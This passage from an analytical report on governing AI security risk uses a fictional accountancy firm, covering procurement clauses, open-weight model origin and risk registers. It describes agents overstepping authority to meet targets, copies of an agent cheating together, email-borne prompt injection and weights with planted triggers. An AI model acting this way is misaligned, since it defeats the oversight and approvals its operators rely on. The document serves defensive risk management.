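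The comparison with employees is most misleading when a firm runs many copies of one model. A company's 700 employees would be very unlikely to all join the same break-in over a weekend. OpenAI's agents did roughly that, partly because they had similar problems and partly because they could share what they found. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copies don't always behave alike, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, but a firm can't rely on any of its agents refusing.

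This weakens one of the oldest controls on insiders, the rule that a second person must check the first person's work. Suppose the email agent wrongly sends unapproved figures in 4% of cases, and the firm adds a second agent that misses 4% of the errors it reviews. If the two fail independently, errors get through in 0.16% of cases. If the second agent is a copy of the first and fails on exactly the same cases, the rate stays at 4%. The rate for two copies is probably somewhere between the two. A different model might be a better reviewer, but ordinary software that blocks any tax figure an accountant hasn't approved would be simpler and wouldn't depend on a model.

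## How procurement and contracts mix the threats

If the accountancy firm buys its email agent from a supplier, only the supplier can build in that block on unapproved tax figures, and the best time to ask for it is before signing the contract. But the subject may never come up, because the usual process for buying software developed around checking whether the supplier will keep the buyer's data safe.

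### A process designed for cloud software

A buyer typically sends the supplier a security questionnaire and asks for a certificate, such as one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. They agree terms on how the supplier may handle personal data, and the buyer then adds the product to a list of approved software.

This suits cloud software, which runs on the supplier's servers. Customers hand over their data and can't inspect the servers that hold it, so they need some assurance. The *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) pairs a catalogue of security controls with yes/no questions about them. It is published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing. In June 2026 the alliance released the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which it describes as an extension of the cloud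 version. The questions cover governance, security, privacy and resilience.

The AI questionnaire is based on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The matrix labels each objective by threat category and by who is responsible for the control, so a buyer could, with some effort, sort the objectives by the role AI plays. A buyer who reduces the answers to a single pass or fail loses these distinctions.

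At the accountancy firm, this process would deal with leakage best. It should reveal whether a supplier trains on customers' text or keeps it for years, but it would miss the trainee's personal chatbot account, which the firm didn't buy. A good questionnaire can establish whether the supplier tests for prompt injection, but not what a stranger could steal, because that depends on which files the firm connects. It has the same limit for an agent that oversteps its authority, because the supplier can't know what the firm will authorise. The process wouldn't cover the fraudster who writes to the payroll clerk, because the fraudster isn't a supplier.

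### What the US government puts in its contracts

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets seven requirements for how agencies organise their AI purchases. One requires agencies to protect personal information, and another requires contracts that permanently bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. A third favours American-made AI, and the other four deal with procedures, shared guidance and when contractors should disclose that they use AI. None of the seven mentions outsiders manipulating the AI, although the memo leaves the government's other security policies in force.

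OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to make sure that their language model contracts included terms on political and factual neutrality, which has little to do with security.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, tried to put all this into one standard clause. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), contains 24 operative terms, counting each numbered paragraph and the two unnumbered paragraphs on suppliers' responsibility and privacy.

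| Subject | Terms | Role that the terms address |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own, use, store or see the government's data | 6 | Leakage channel |
| Human oversight, including a summary of an agent's steps | 1 | Insider agent, and to some extent attack surface |
| Disclosure, documentation, incident reports and notice of changes | 8 | Potentially any, but mostly by passing on information |
| Licences, data export and access to replacement models | 5 | None |
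| Country of origin, neutrality, and the government's right to test and suspend | 4 | None directly |

Some of these could go in a different row. For example, one of the data terms also requires monitoring for unauthorised access by "external and internal threat actors", which might cover a hijacked agent. But the draft never mentions prompt injection, although its title refers to safeguarding AI systems.

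Two of the terms could have wider uses than their headings suggest. One lets the government run its own automated tests, including for safety, at any time on the system as deployed and configured for its users. An agency could use this right to test its own agent with hostile emails or tempting shortcuts. The oversight term is also useful, but it relies on the AI system to summarise its own steps, so an agency would still need independent logs.

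The incident-reporting term could miss some cases because it borrows its definition of an incident from a 2014 law on federal information security, and such definitions may not cover harm caused by an authorised agent. A contractor whose agent sent out unapproved figures might conclude in good faith that there was nothing to report.

### How the clause became a clause about data

GSA published a revised draft in June, retitled "Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets this as a shift from protecting the system to protecting the data inside it. The firm cautions that the change may be in name only, because many of the terms still gave the government considerable control over the system.

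The June draft went further on data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes detailed "eyes off" controls meant to stop the supplier's staff from reading government data. One control requires audit logs that track what the system processes without recording the data itself.

The privacy term protects well against a curious employee at the supplier, but it would hinder an investigation after a prompt injection. An investigator would want to see the hostile email, which counts as government data because the draft's definitions cover anything the government submits to the model. The supplier's logs would therefore show that the agent had read something and then sent a file to a stranger, but not what it had read. An agency could solve this by keeping its own copy of what the agent reads, provided someone realised that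 the privacy term made this necessary.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's normal rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it expressly covers agentic systems, and it also covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. The June draft had exempted AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, which left it unclear whether the exemption applied to an assistant like Copilot, the target of EchoLeak.

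GSA also narrowed which companies the clause binds. Contractors now have to pass its requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Nvidia's principle works for leaks, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but not for prompt injection. How easily a stranger can hijack an agent depends partly on how the developer trained the model. A developer that publishes its weights and never sees a government document can still release a model that follows instructions in any email it reads. The contractor remains responsible to the government, but it can retrain the model to be more resistant only if it has the skills and the money.

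### What "Chinese AI risk" includes

The dispute over where models come from mixes threats in the same way. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Its examples of companies using them are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

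"Chinese AI risk" covers several separate worries. One is that customers' data will go to China. That happens when a company uses a model through its Chinese developer's own service, and it stops if the company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. (A hijacked agent could still send the data somewhere, but that would be true of any model.)

A developer could also train a model to work normally until it meets a certain phrase, and then to write programs with a security hole. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the behaviour is in the weights. It does stop the developer from changing the company's copy later, which matters because GSA had specifically asked commenters about foreign owners making covert changes to a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in its version of the joint report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways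 that ordinary tests may miss. It adds that other companies can adapt and rename a model and put it in their own products without disclosing its origin.

Buyers may also worry that a Chinese model will be easier to hijack. That depends on the particular model, so someone has to test it. Its resistance to hijacking will be the same on a server in Ohio as on one in Hangzhou.

Dependence on a model's developer is a commercial worry. The committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, but it still relies on the developer for better versions.

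The committee's foreword also describes attackers who use Chinese models. In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A purchasing ban has no effect on this threat because it binds only buyers, so citing the Korean break-ins as an argument for the ban confuses the tools attackers use with those organisations buy. The joint report also recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences, which suits this threat better.

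| Worry | Does running the weights on the buyer's own servers remove it? | Would a ban on buying Chinese models remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Yes | Yes, for data sent through those models |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | No, though the developer can't alter the copy later | Yes, if the buyer can recognise renamed versions |
| Weak resistance to prompt injection | No | Only if the replacement is more resistant |
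| Dependence on the developer | Only in part | Yes, but the buyer may come to depend on someone else |
| Attackers using Chinese models | No | No |

The best argument for a ban is that a model may have hidden behaviour. If tests can't reliably find a planted trigger, a buyer may reasonably decide to avoid developers it doesn't trust. Even then, the ban would work only as well as the buyer's records of what its software contains, and the committee admits such records are hard to compile.

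Country of origin is a much poorer guide to a model's other faults. The two models that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests were both American. A ban also costs money. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wants to keep access to open-weight models partly because they lower the cost of AI. Its members benefit from cheap models, but the House committee also lists low prices among the reasons companies adopt Chinese models.

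GSA's treatment of foreign models became more precise with each draft. In March it banned all foreign AI, including components. By June it had replaced the ban with criteria such as who controls the developer and whether a foreign government could compel the developer to disclose data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

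The final clause relaxes the foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers have published their code and training data as well as their weights, but not for models with only published weights. This distinction makes sense if the worry is hidden behaviour, because outsiders can look for tampering in the training data. It makes less sense if the worry is data going abroad, since a buyer can run either kind of model in its own country.

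### One approval for many different systems

A product list records whether the email agent is approved, but the supplier may offer optional connections to the firm's mailbox, client files, calendar, payment system and web browser. Since each of these five connections can be on or off, the firm can set the agent up in 32 ways, and whoever approved it probably had one of them in mind.

Suppose the firm approves the agent for drafting replies, with access only to the mailbox. Six months later a colleague connects the client files to make the drafts more accurate, and then someone lets the agent send routine replies by itself. A hijack could now do far more damage, but the questionnaire, certificate and contract are unchanged, and the supplier would still give the same answers.

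Contracts provide for change, but mostly for changes the supplier makes. All four change-management terms in GSA's March draft cover supplier changes, such as replacing a model, bringing in a new service provider, and any change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, which the contractor must report within seven days. These notices help because a new version of a model may be easier to hijack than the old one. But an agency won't learn from them that one of its own staff has connected the agent to the payroll system.

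The final clause partly fixes this. Where compliance depends on how the buyer configures the model, the contractor has to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure it properly. OMB's memo on buying AI also helps. It has agencies consider how they are likely to use a system and encourages them to see a product demonstrated in conditions close to their own, including on their own networks.

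An organisation can apply the same idea by approving a use instead of a product. The approval would name the model, the data it can read, the actions it can take and the people whose text can reach it. If any of these changes, the approval lapses until somebody reviews the use again. The chat assistant, which only drafts letters, might need a new review once a year. The email agent would have needed two in about six months, which is inconvenient, but both changes made it considerably more dangerous.

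### What the supplier can fix and what the buyer can

The supplier and the buyer can each fix different things, and the division is different for each role.

| Role | What the supplier can fix | What the buyer can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool | Very little through the firm's AI contract; its web host and firewall maker can supply patches quickly | Payment checks, secure logins and its own patching |
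| Leakage channel | How long it stores text, who can read it, and faults in its product | What staff paste, who can open which files, and whether staff can share links |
| Attack surface | The model's resistance, and a design that keeps outside text away from powerful actions | Which files and actions the agent can reach |
| Insider agent | The model's tendency to take shortcuts, and an approval step that the agent can't bypass | The goal, the limits of the agent's authority, and its permissions |

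The accountancy firm could write a strict contract and still have its agent hijacked through permissions the firm itself granted. It could also choose the right permissions and find that the supplier's software can't restrict the agent to one client at a time. The firm and the supplier therefore depend on each other to deal with both the attack surface and the insider agent.

Some standards reflect this better than the purchasing rules do. The UK government's code of practice for AI security assigns separate duties to the developers of a model, the organisations that operate it and those that look after its data. It also limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to work. ETSI, a European standards body, based its own baseline requirements for AI security (TS 104 223) on the British code. A buyer could attach these to a contract unchanged, but would still have to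 work out which duties are its own.

GSA tried a similar division in June, with separate requirements for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, but dropped the four definitions from the final clause. Contractors had complained about the burden. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that most contractors only integrate or use models, and can take responsibility only for what they control. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers of open-weight models who don't host a service.

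Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave nobody answerable for a model that is easy to hijack, because the integrator didn't train it and the developer isn't a party to the contract. The final clause avoids that gap by keeping the main contractor responsible, which gives the contractor a reason to choose its model carefully. That may be the most a contract can achieve when the developer has given the model away.

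### Whose AI does an insurance policy exclude?

The difference between the four roles may also matter when the accountancy firm makes an insurance claim. Suppose its insurer adds an exclusion for any loss "arising from the use of artificial intelligence", and the payroll clerk then pays a fraudster who has cloned the managing partner's voice. Read literally, the exclusion would apply because the fraudster used AI, even if the firm never had. The firm would lose cover for payment fraud, an old risk that it probably bought the policy to insure against.

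If the exclusion applied to "the insured's use of artificial intelligence", the fraud would still be covered, but losses from a hijacked agent, an overreaching agent or a trainee pasting material into an AI tool might not be. The firm would need to know which of these gaps it had before deciding what other cover to buy.

The broader wording would also be difficult to apply, because someone would have to establish whether a model or a person wrote the fraudulent email, which is hard to tell from the text. A firm that relies on its policy should therefore get a written answer from the insurer on how it would treat one example of each role.

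### What a small purchasing team can manage

Purchasing staff can reasonably reply that they don't have time for all this. Suppose a firm has 40 suppliers, and reading and checking each answer takes three minutes. A questionnaire with one question for each of the 243 objectives in the AI Controls Matrix would take about 12 hours per supplier, or 13 working weeks for all 40. The accountancy firm has 800 staff, and probably none of them does this full-time.

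A supplier that receives hundreds of long questionnaires will keep a file of standard answers and paste them in, so the extra questions may produce more text but no more information. A short form that every buyer uses at least gives the supplier a reason to answer it properly once.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM-Lite and CAIQ-Lite* (2024) cuts the group's catalogue of cloud controls from 197 to 91, with 124 accompanying questions. The US government has also been cutting back. In January 2026, its budget office withdrew two memos that had required agencies to obtain security assurances from their software suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

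The purchasers are right about length, but a short form can still distinguish between threats, depending largely on how its questions are worded. Every supplier is likely to answer yes to "Do you protect against prompt injection?", and most would be telling the truth. Anthropic could have answered yes for Claude Fable 5.1, whose results varied enormously from one injection test to another. It would be better to ask how often attacks succeed, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether they could adapt to the defences. A supplier with no figures would find that hard to answer from a file of standard responses.

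The accountancy firm could add that question to a short form, along with one on whether it can block particular actions outside the model and one on how much notice it will get before the model changes. It would send these three questions only to suppliers whose AI reads outsiders' text or takes actions. If five of the 40 suppliers fit that description and each answer takes ten minutes to check, the form would add two and a half hours of work.

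The firm also has to decide for itself what it will connect the product to, because no supplier can answer that. For the email agent, the answer matters more than anything on the supplier's certificate.

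## What separation would change: one firm's risk register reworked

The accountancy firm keeps a risk register, a list of what could go wrong that the partners review every quarter. Its only line on AI reads "AI risk: high". Many firms have done less. *AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 63% of the firms using AI in one survey had no formal security or usage policy. Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026) reports another survey, in which 83% of working chartered accountants used AI at least weekly but fewer than half of respondents had received AI training through their organisations.

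### From one entry to four

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) explains that a complete entry should describe the source of the risk, the conditions that allow harm, the resources affected and the likely result. In one example, construction work cuts an unprotected cable and the company loses access to its financial systems. An entry that reads "AI risk: high" includes none of these details. NIST also observes that companies commonly treat complex systems "as a single source of risk" without understanding how the risks within them connect.

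The word "high" is not much help either. Many organisations use tables that turn rough ratings of frequency and severity into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such tables can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and that a typical one may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The firm could replace its one line with these four.

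| Entry | Cause | Owner | Main control | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool | An outsider uses AI to imitate a partner or client | Finance director | Staff ring back on a number from the firm's records before any urgent payment | Send the payroll clerk a fake urgent request | More urgent requests, or callers who discourage a return call |
| Leakage channel | Staff put client data into an AI service on poor terms, or share it too widely | Data protection manager | An approved assistant, and a filter on what staff type into chatbots | Upload a dummy client file to a public chatbot | More visits to unapproved chatbot sites |
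| Attack surface | The email agent obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message | IT manager | The agent can open only the sender's own file | Email the agent hidden instructions to send a dummy client's tax return | The agent tries to open a file that doesn't match the sender |
| Insider agent | The agent sends unapproved tax figures to meet a target | The manager who sets its targets | Software blocks any figure that an accountant hasn't approved | Replay old queries with no accountant available to approve figures | Unanswered queries fall but approvals don't rise |

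The attacker's tool entry should go in the firm's existing line on fraud. Each owner has the authority to change the main control.

The fake request would show whether the clerk knows what to do. Young (2026), in *One in five employers has no policy on AI phishing*, reports that 61% of workers had received no training on AI cyber threats in the past year. The firm should run the same test on the email agent before and after each change. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which describes a method for assessing the security of generative AI, reports that fixes cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15% in one case study. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent security, recommends treating a change to an agent's prompt as seriously as a change to live software, so the firm should also repeat the test when it rewords an instruction.

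Warning signs matter because all four events are so rare that a year without one proves little. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) includes a sample register that attaches a "management trigger" to each risk, including the risk of a programming agent trying to deploy software or read secrets. For the email agent, one warning sign would be a fall in unanswered queries from 60 to zero in a week when accountants approved no more figures than usual. The manager should find out why before treating the fall as an improvement.

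### Eight controls against the four roles

In the next table, a control rated "strong" for a role should cut the expected loss from that role by at least half, and one rated "partial" should cut it by less.

| Control | Attacker's tool | Leakage channel | Attack surface | Insider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back before payments | Strong: exposes an impostor | None: no payment takes place | None: the agent makes no payments | None: the agent makes no payments |
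| Fast patching | Partial: closes software flaws, but fraud needs none | None: pasting needs no flaw | Partial: repairs the software around the model, but the model may still obey hostile text | None: the agent uses access it already has |
| Filter on staff prompts | None: the fraudster's prompts never reach it | Strong: stops most pastes on work computers | Partial: catches hostile text that staff paste in | None: the manager's request looks harmless |
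| Approved assistant with short storage | None: the fraudster uses another tool | Partial: some staff will keep their personal accounts | None: it doesn't change what the email agent reads | None: it doesn't change the agent's target |
| Access to the sender's file only | None: the fraudster writes to the clerk | Partial: the agent can't confuse two clients, but staff can still paste | Strong: leaves little to steal | Partial: unapproved figures come from the right file |
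| A person approves the agent's emails | None: the fraud doesn't pass through the agent | Partial: catches some replies to the wrong client | Strong: a reviewer can spot a stranger's address | Strong: a reviewer can spot missing approval |
| Software blocks unapproved figures | None: the fraudster sends no tax figures | None: pastes don't pass through the agent | Partial: last year's approved return can still go out | Strong: the agent can't send them, whatever its target |
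| Logs that the agent can't alter | Partial: reveal strange logins | Partial: show some of what left the firm | Partial: preserve the hostile email | Partial: show what the agent did |

Only the logs help in every column, mostly after the damage has begun. The access limit, which applies David C's rule on privileges, works well only against a hijack.

These marks are judgements, and there isn't much research to check them against. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) notes that no authority collects the evidence and ranks security controls by how well they work. In its review of studies, the most effective measure was managing what outsiders can reach, followed by patching quickly. Patching gets only two partial marks in the table because the table covers only threats that involve AI. A firm that set its whole security budget from this table would spend too little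 on patching, which also stops attackers who don't use AI.

### What the firm would save

Every number in this calculation is fictional. The costs per event are higher than in the earlier examples because they now include lost clients, legal fees and staff time.

| Entry | Events a year | Cost per event | Expected yearly loss | Prompt filter saves | Approval of emails saves | Call-backs save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
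| Attacker's tool | 0.5 | £400,000 | £200,000 | £0 | £0 | £100,000 (50%) |
| Leakage channel | 2 | £30,000 | £60,000 | £42,000 (70%) | £6,000 (10%) | £0 |
| Attack surface | 0.2 | £900,000 | £180,000 | £18,000 (10%) | £108,000 (60%) | £0 |
| Insider agent | 0.3 | £300,000 | £90,000 | £0 | £45,000 (50%) | £0 |
| All | 3 | | £530,000 | £60,000 | £159,000 | £100,000 |

The filter would prevent 47% of incidents, compared with 16% for approval and 8% for call-backs, but it would save the least money. Counting incidents would therefore be misleading, as it was with the firm's earlier figures.

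The controls also cost money. Suppose the agent sends 50 emails a day on 250 working days a year, and an accountant whose time costs £40 an hour spends two minutes checking each one. Approval then takes about 417 hours and costs nearly £17,000 a year. If the filter costs £20,000 and the call-backs £2,000, the net savings are about £142,000 for approval, £98,000 for call-backs and £40,000 for the filter. The call-backs save by far the most for each pound spent, so the firm should start with them.

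The firm can't always add together the savings from different controls. Adding the two columns gives £219,000 for the filter and approval, but this counts some savings twice, because approval would also have stopped some of the hostile instructions that the filter catches. If the two controls work independently, together they save £204,000.

### When the answer changes

If the firm estimated from its web logs that it had 20 leaks a year instead of two, the expected loss from leakage would rise to £600,000. The filter would then save £438,000 and approval £213,000, so the filter would be the better purchase. The two save the same amount at 7.5 leaks a year.

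Separating the entries therefore shows the partners what they need to find out, though it doesn't settle what they should buy. They need a good idea of whether there are more than seven or eight leaks a year, but not a precise count. With a single entry for "AI risk", nobody would know that the choice depended on the number of leaks.

The cost estimates are even less reliable. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey, asked businesses about their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year. The median cost was £0 for businesses overall and £30 for medium and large ones, where the costliest 5% of cases cost £10,000 or more. The firm's £900,000 estimate for a hijacked agent looks too high beside these figures, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the firm counts only successful attacks, and only 19% of the affected businesses reported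 any bad outcome. DSIT also warns that very costly incidents are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size.

If every event cost a tenth of what the firm assumed, the controls would still rank in the same order by savings, but approval would save £15,900 and cost nearly £17,000. The filter would lose the firm £14,000 a year. Only the call-backs would still be worth having, with a net saving of £8,000. The partners should therefore test the result with several cost estimates before they commit to anything expensive.

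### Sorting an incident

When something goes wrong, the firm can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Did the incident happen without any part played by the firm's own AI or its staff's use of AI? If so, it belongs under attacker's tool, in the fraud or hacking line. Nobody has to prove that a machine wrote the email.
2. Did the AI act on text from someone with no authority to instruct it? This is the attack surface.
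3. Did the AI take a step that nobody had authorised in order to complete its task? This is the insider agent.
4. Did data reach someone not entitled to it? This is the leakage channel.

Anything left over, such as a wrong figure that nobody checked, goes to quality control.

The order of the questions matters because a hijacked agent usually leaks data as well, so a firm that asked about data first would record an attack like EchoLeak as a data leak rather than a hijacking.

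The question about instructions is often the hardest to answer, because an investigator needs to see what the agent read. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* advises organisations to weigh the pros and cons of logging when choosing a suitable level, since the level affects how well they can investigate. Keeping every email the agent reads would help, but it would also create another store of client data that could leak. The firm might keep the emails' full text for 30 days and only a record of the agent's actions after that.

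Whether a stranger hijacked the agent or the agent overstepped by itself, the firm should first suspend the agent's account, save the logs and work out which clients to tell. Supporters of integration are right that one incident plan can cover these steps. Once the immediate danger is over, the firm should classify the incident, because the class affects what it needs to change.

### Incidents with several steps

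Some incidents belong under more than one entry. Suppose the following happens to the firm over a fortnight.

| Step | Class | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee shares a chatbot conversation about a client through a public link | Leakage channel | Switching off public links |
| A fraudster finds the page and has a language model write an email in the client's style | Attacker's tool | Nothing the firm controls |
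| Hidden instructions in the email make the agent draft a reply with another client's tax return attached | Attack surface | Access to the sender's file only |
| The agent sends the draft without approval to clear its queue, which the hidden text didn't ask for | Insider agent | An approval step that the agent can't bypass |
| The fraudster uses the return to pose as the other client and has the clerk pay a refund into a new account | Attacker's tool | A call-back to the client |

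If the firm classified the whole event by how it began, it would switch off public links but leave the agent able to open every client's file. If it classified the event as fraud, it would introduce call-backs, but the agent would still ignore approvals. When the firm classifies each step separately, it sees four points at which it could have stopped the event.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses a model that divides an agent's work into perception, reasoning, action and memory. The survey similarly argues that failures spread from one stage to the next, so the defences at each stage need to work together.

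Classing each step separately could lead the firm to count the same loss more than once. If the fraud cost £400,000 and the firm entered that sum under all four roles, its records would show a loss of £1.6 million. It should record the loss once, under an incident number, and list the steps beneath it. When the partners later consider a control that would have stopped the fraud at any one of those steps, they can credit it with preventing the full £400,000 loss, but two such controls together would still have saved only £400,000.

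This much analysis takes time, so the firm should keep it for serious incidents. A single paste into a chatbot needs one line.

### The cost of keeping four entries

A firm of ten people can't find four owners, but one partner can own all four entries as long as they stay separate on the page. The owner's authority matters more than the number of owners. DSIT found that 31% of businesses, and 68% of large ones, had someone on the board responsible for cyber security, so in many firms nobody senior owns even the ordinary cyber risks. If each entry takes half an hour to review every quarter, four entries take eight hours a year.

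The entries should also fit into existing work. The developers in the email system study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues said they would need templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system before they adopted any of the threat-modelling methods. One wrote that the link to tickets "alone would make a huge difference". NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) suggests keeping the register short and putting the details in a separate record. It also criticises organisations that run cyber risk and wider business risk as "separate stovepipes". A separate register for the four AI entries could easily become another stovepipe, so the firm should put them in its main register.

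Shared controls are a more serious difficulty. Approving the agent's emails saves money under three entries, each with a different owner. Suppose the emails were so complicated that checking them cost £120,000 a year. The IT manager would save £108,000, the manager who sets the agent's targets £45,000 and the data protection manager £6,000. None of them could justify the expense alone, but the firm would gain £39,000. Somebody, probably the finance director, has to add up the savings under all the entries before rejecting a control.

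New classes can also create new gaps. If the agent sends a client called Patel the tax return of another client with the same name, the data protection manager might call it an agent problem and the IT manager might call it a leak. Under the sorting questions it counts as leakage, because the agent took no unauthorised step to complete its task. The choice is partly arbitrary, but a written rule at least makes clear who owns the case. The firm could also add a line for AI problems that fit nowhere else, since a long list there would show that the four entries are missing something.

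Splitting the entries further could solve some of these problems but would make others worse. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) catalogues 55 AI threats and compares them with what insurance policies cover. The paper notes that several threats overlap heavily and that the total partly reflects how finely the catalogue divides them. For example, it lists prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately, although the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. A new entry is worth adding when it would have a different owner or control.

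There is also a risk that the number of entries will influence the budget. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020), 121 people at an American university divided a financial aid budget among six income brackets. They gave families earning up to $75,000 94.7% of the money when five brackets covered those families, but 49.4% when one bracket did. The brackets still affected the results in a second experiment, in which participants saw both sets and could tell that the division was arbitrary. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a similar bias across a wide range of decisions.

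Suppose the accountancy firm's register has five lines, one of them for AI, and the partners divide £100,000 evenly between them, so AI gets £20,000. If they then split the AI line into four, the register has eight lines and AI gets £50,000, though the firm's risks haven't changed. The original £20,000 was just as arbitrary. The partners can avoid this problem by funding each control according to how much it saves.

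### Whether finer threat models lead to better decisions

There is little direct evidence that they do. The best field study of threat modelling, *The Battle for New York* by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The researchers trained 25 of its staff in 2017. The participants proposed 147 ways to reduce threats, 64% of which were new to the organisation. Over the next 120 days, the measures the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts.

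These results are a good reason to do threat modelling, although the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. They provide much less evidence about how finely to divide the threats. In the method that Stevens and colleagues taught, analysts start with the asset on which everything else depends and work out what could disable it. They group hostile governments, insiders and poorly trained users together as threats that exploit the same weaknesses. The most encouraging evidence therefore comes from a method closer to what supporters of integration want.

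A more direct comparison found no clear advantage for detail. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students looked for threats in a home monitoring system. Some examined the system one part at a time, and others examined the interactions between parts, using a larger table of possible threats. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of their answers were correct or in how quickly they found real threats. But the experiment couldn't show that the methods were equally good, and it tested students on a system without AI.

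*Fault trees*, a study of diagrams that show the ways a system can fail, reports that adding detail had only small effects on people's judgements, but that splitting one branch in two made it seem more important. People also barely noticed when something was missing from a tree. That helps to explain how "AI risk: high" could stay in the register through several quarterly reviews without anyone asking about the payroll clerk, but a list of four could hide omissions in the same way.

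Researchers could easily run a fairer test by giving several hundred finance and security managers the same description of a firm, the same prices and the same budget. One group would see a single entry for AI, a second would see four entries sorted by cause, and a third would see four arbitrary entries. The researchers would then compare how much each group's purchases reduced expected loss. They would need the third group to check that any benefit came from sorting threats by cause and not just from a longer list.
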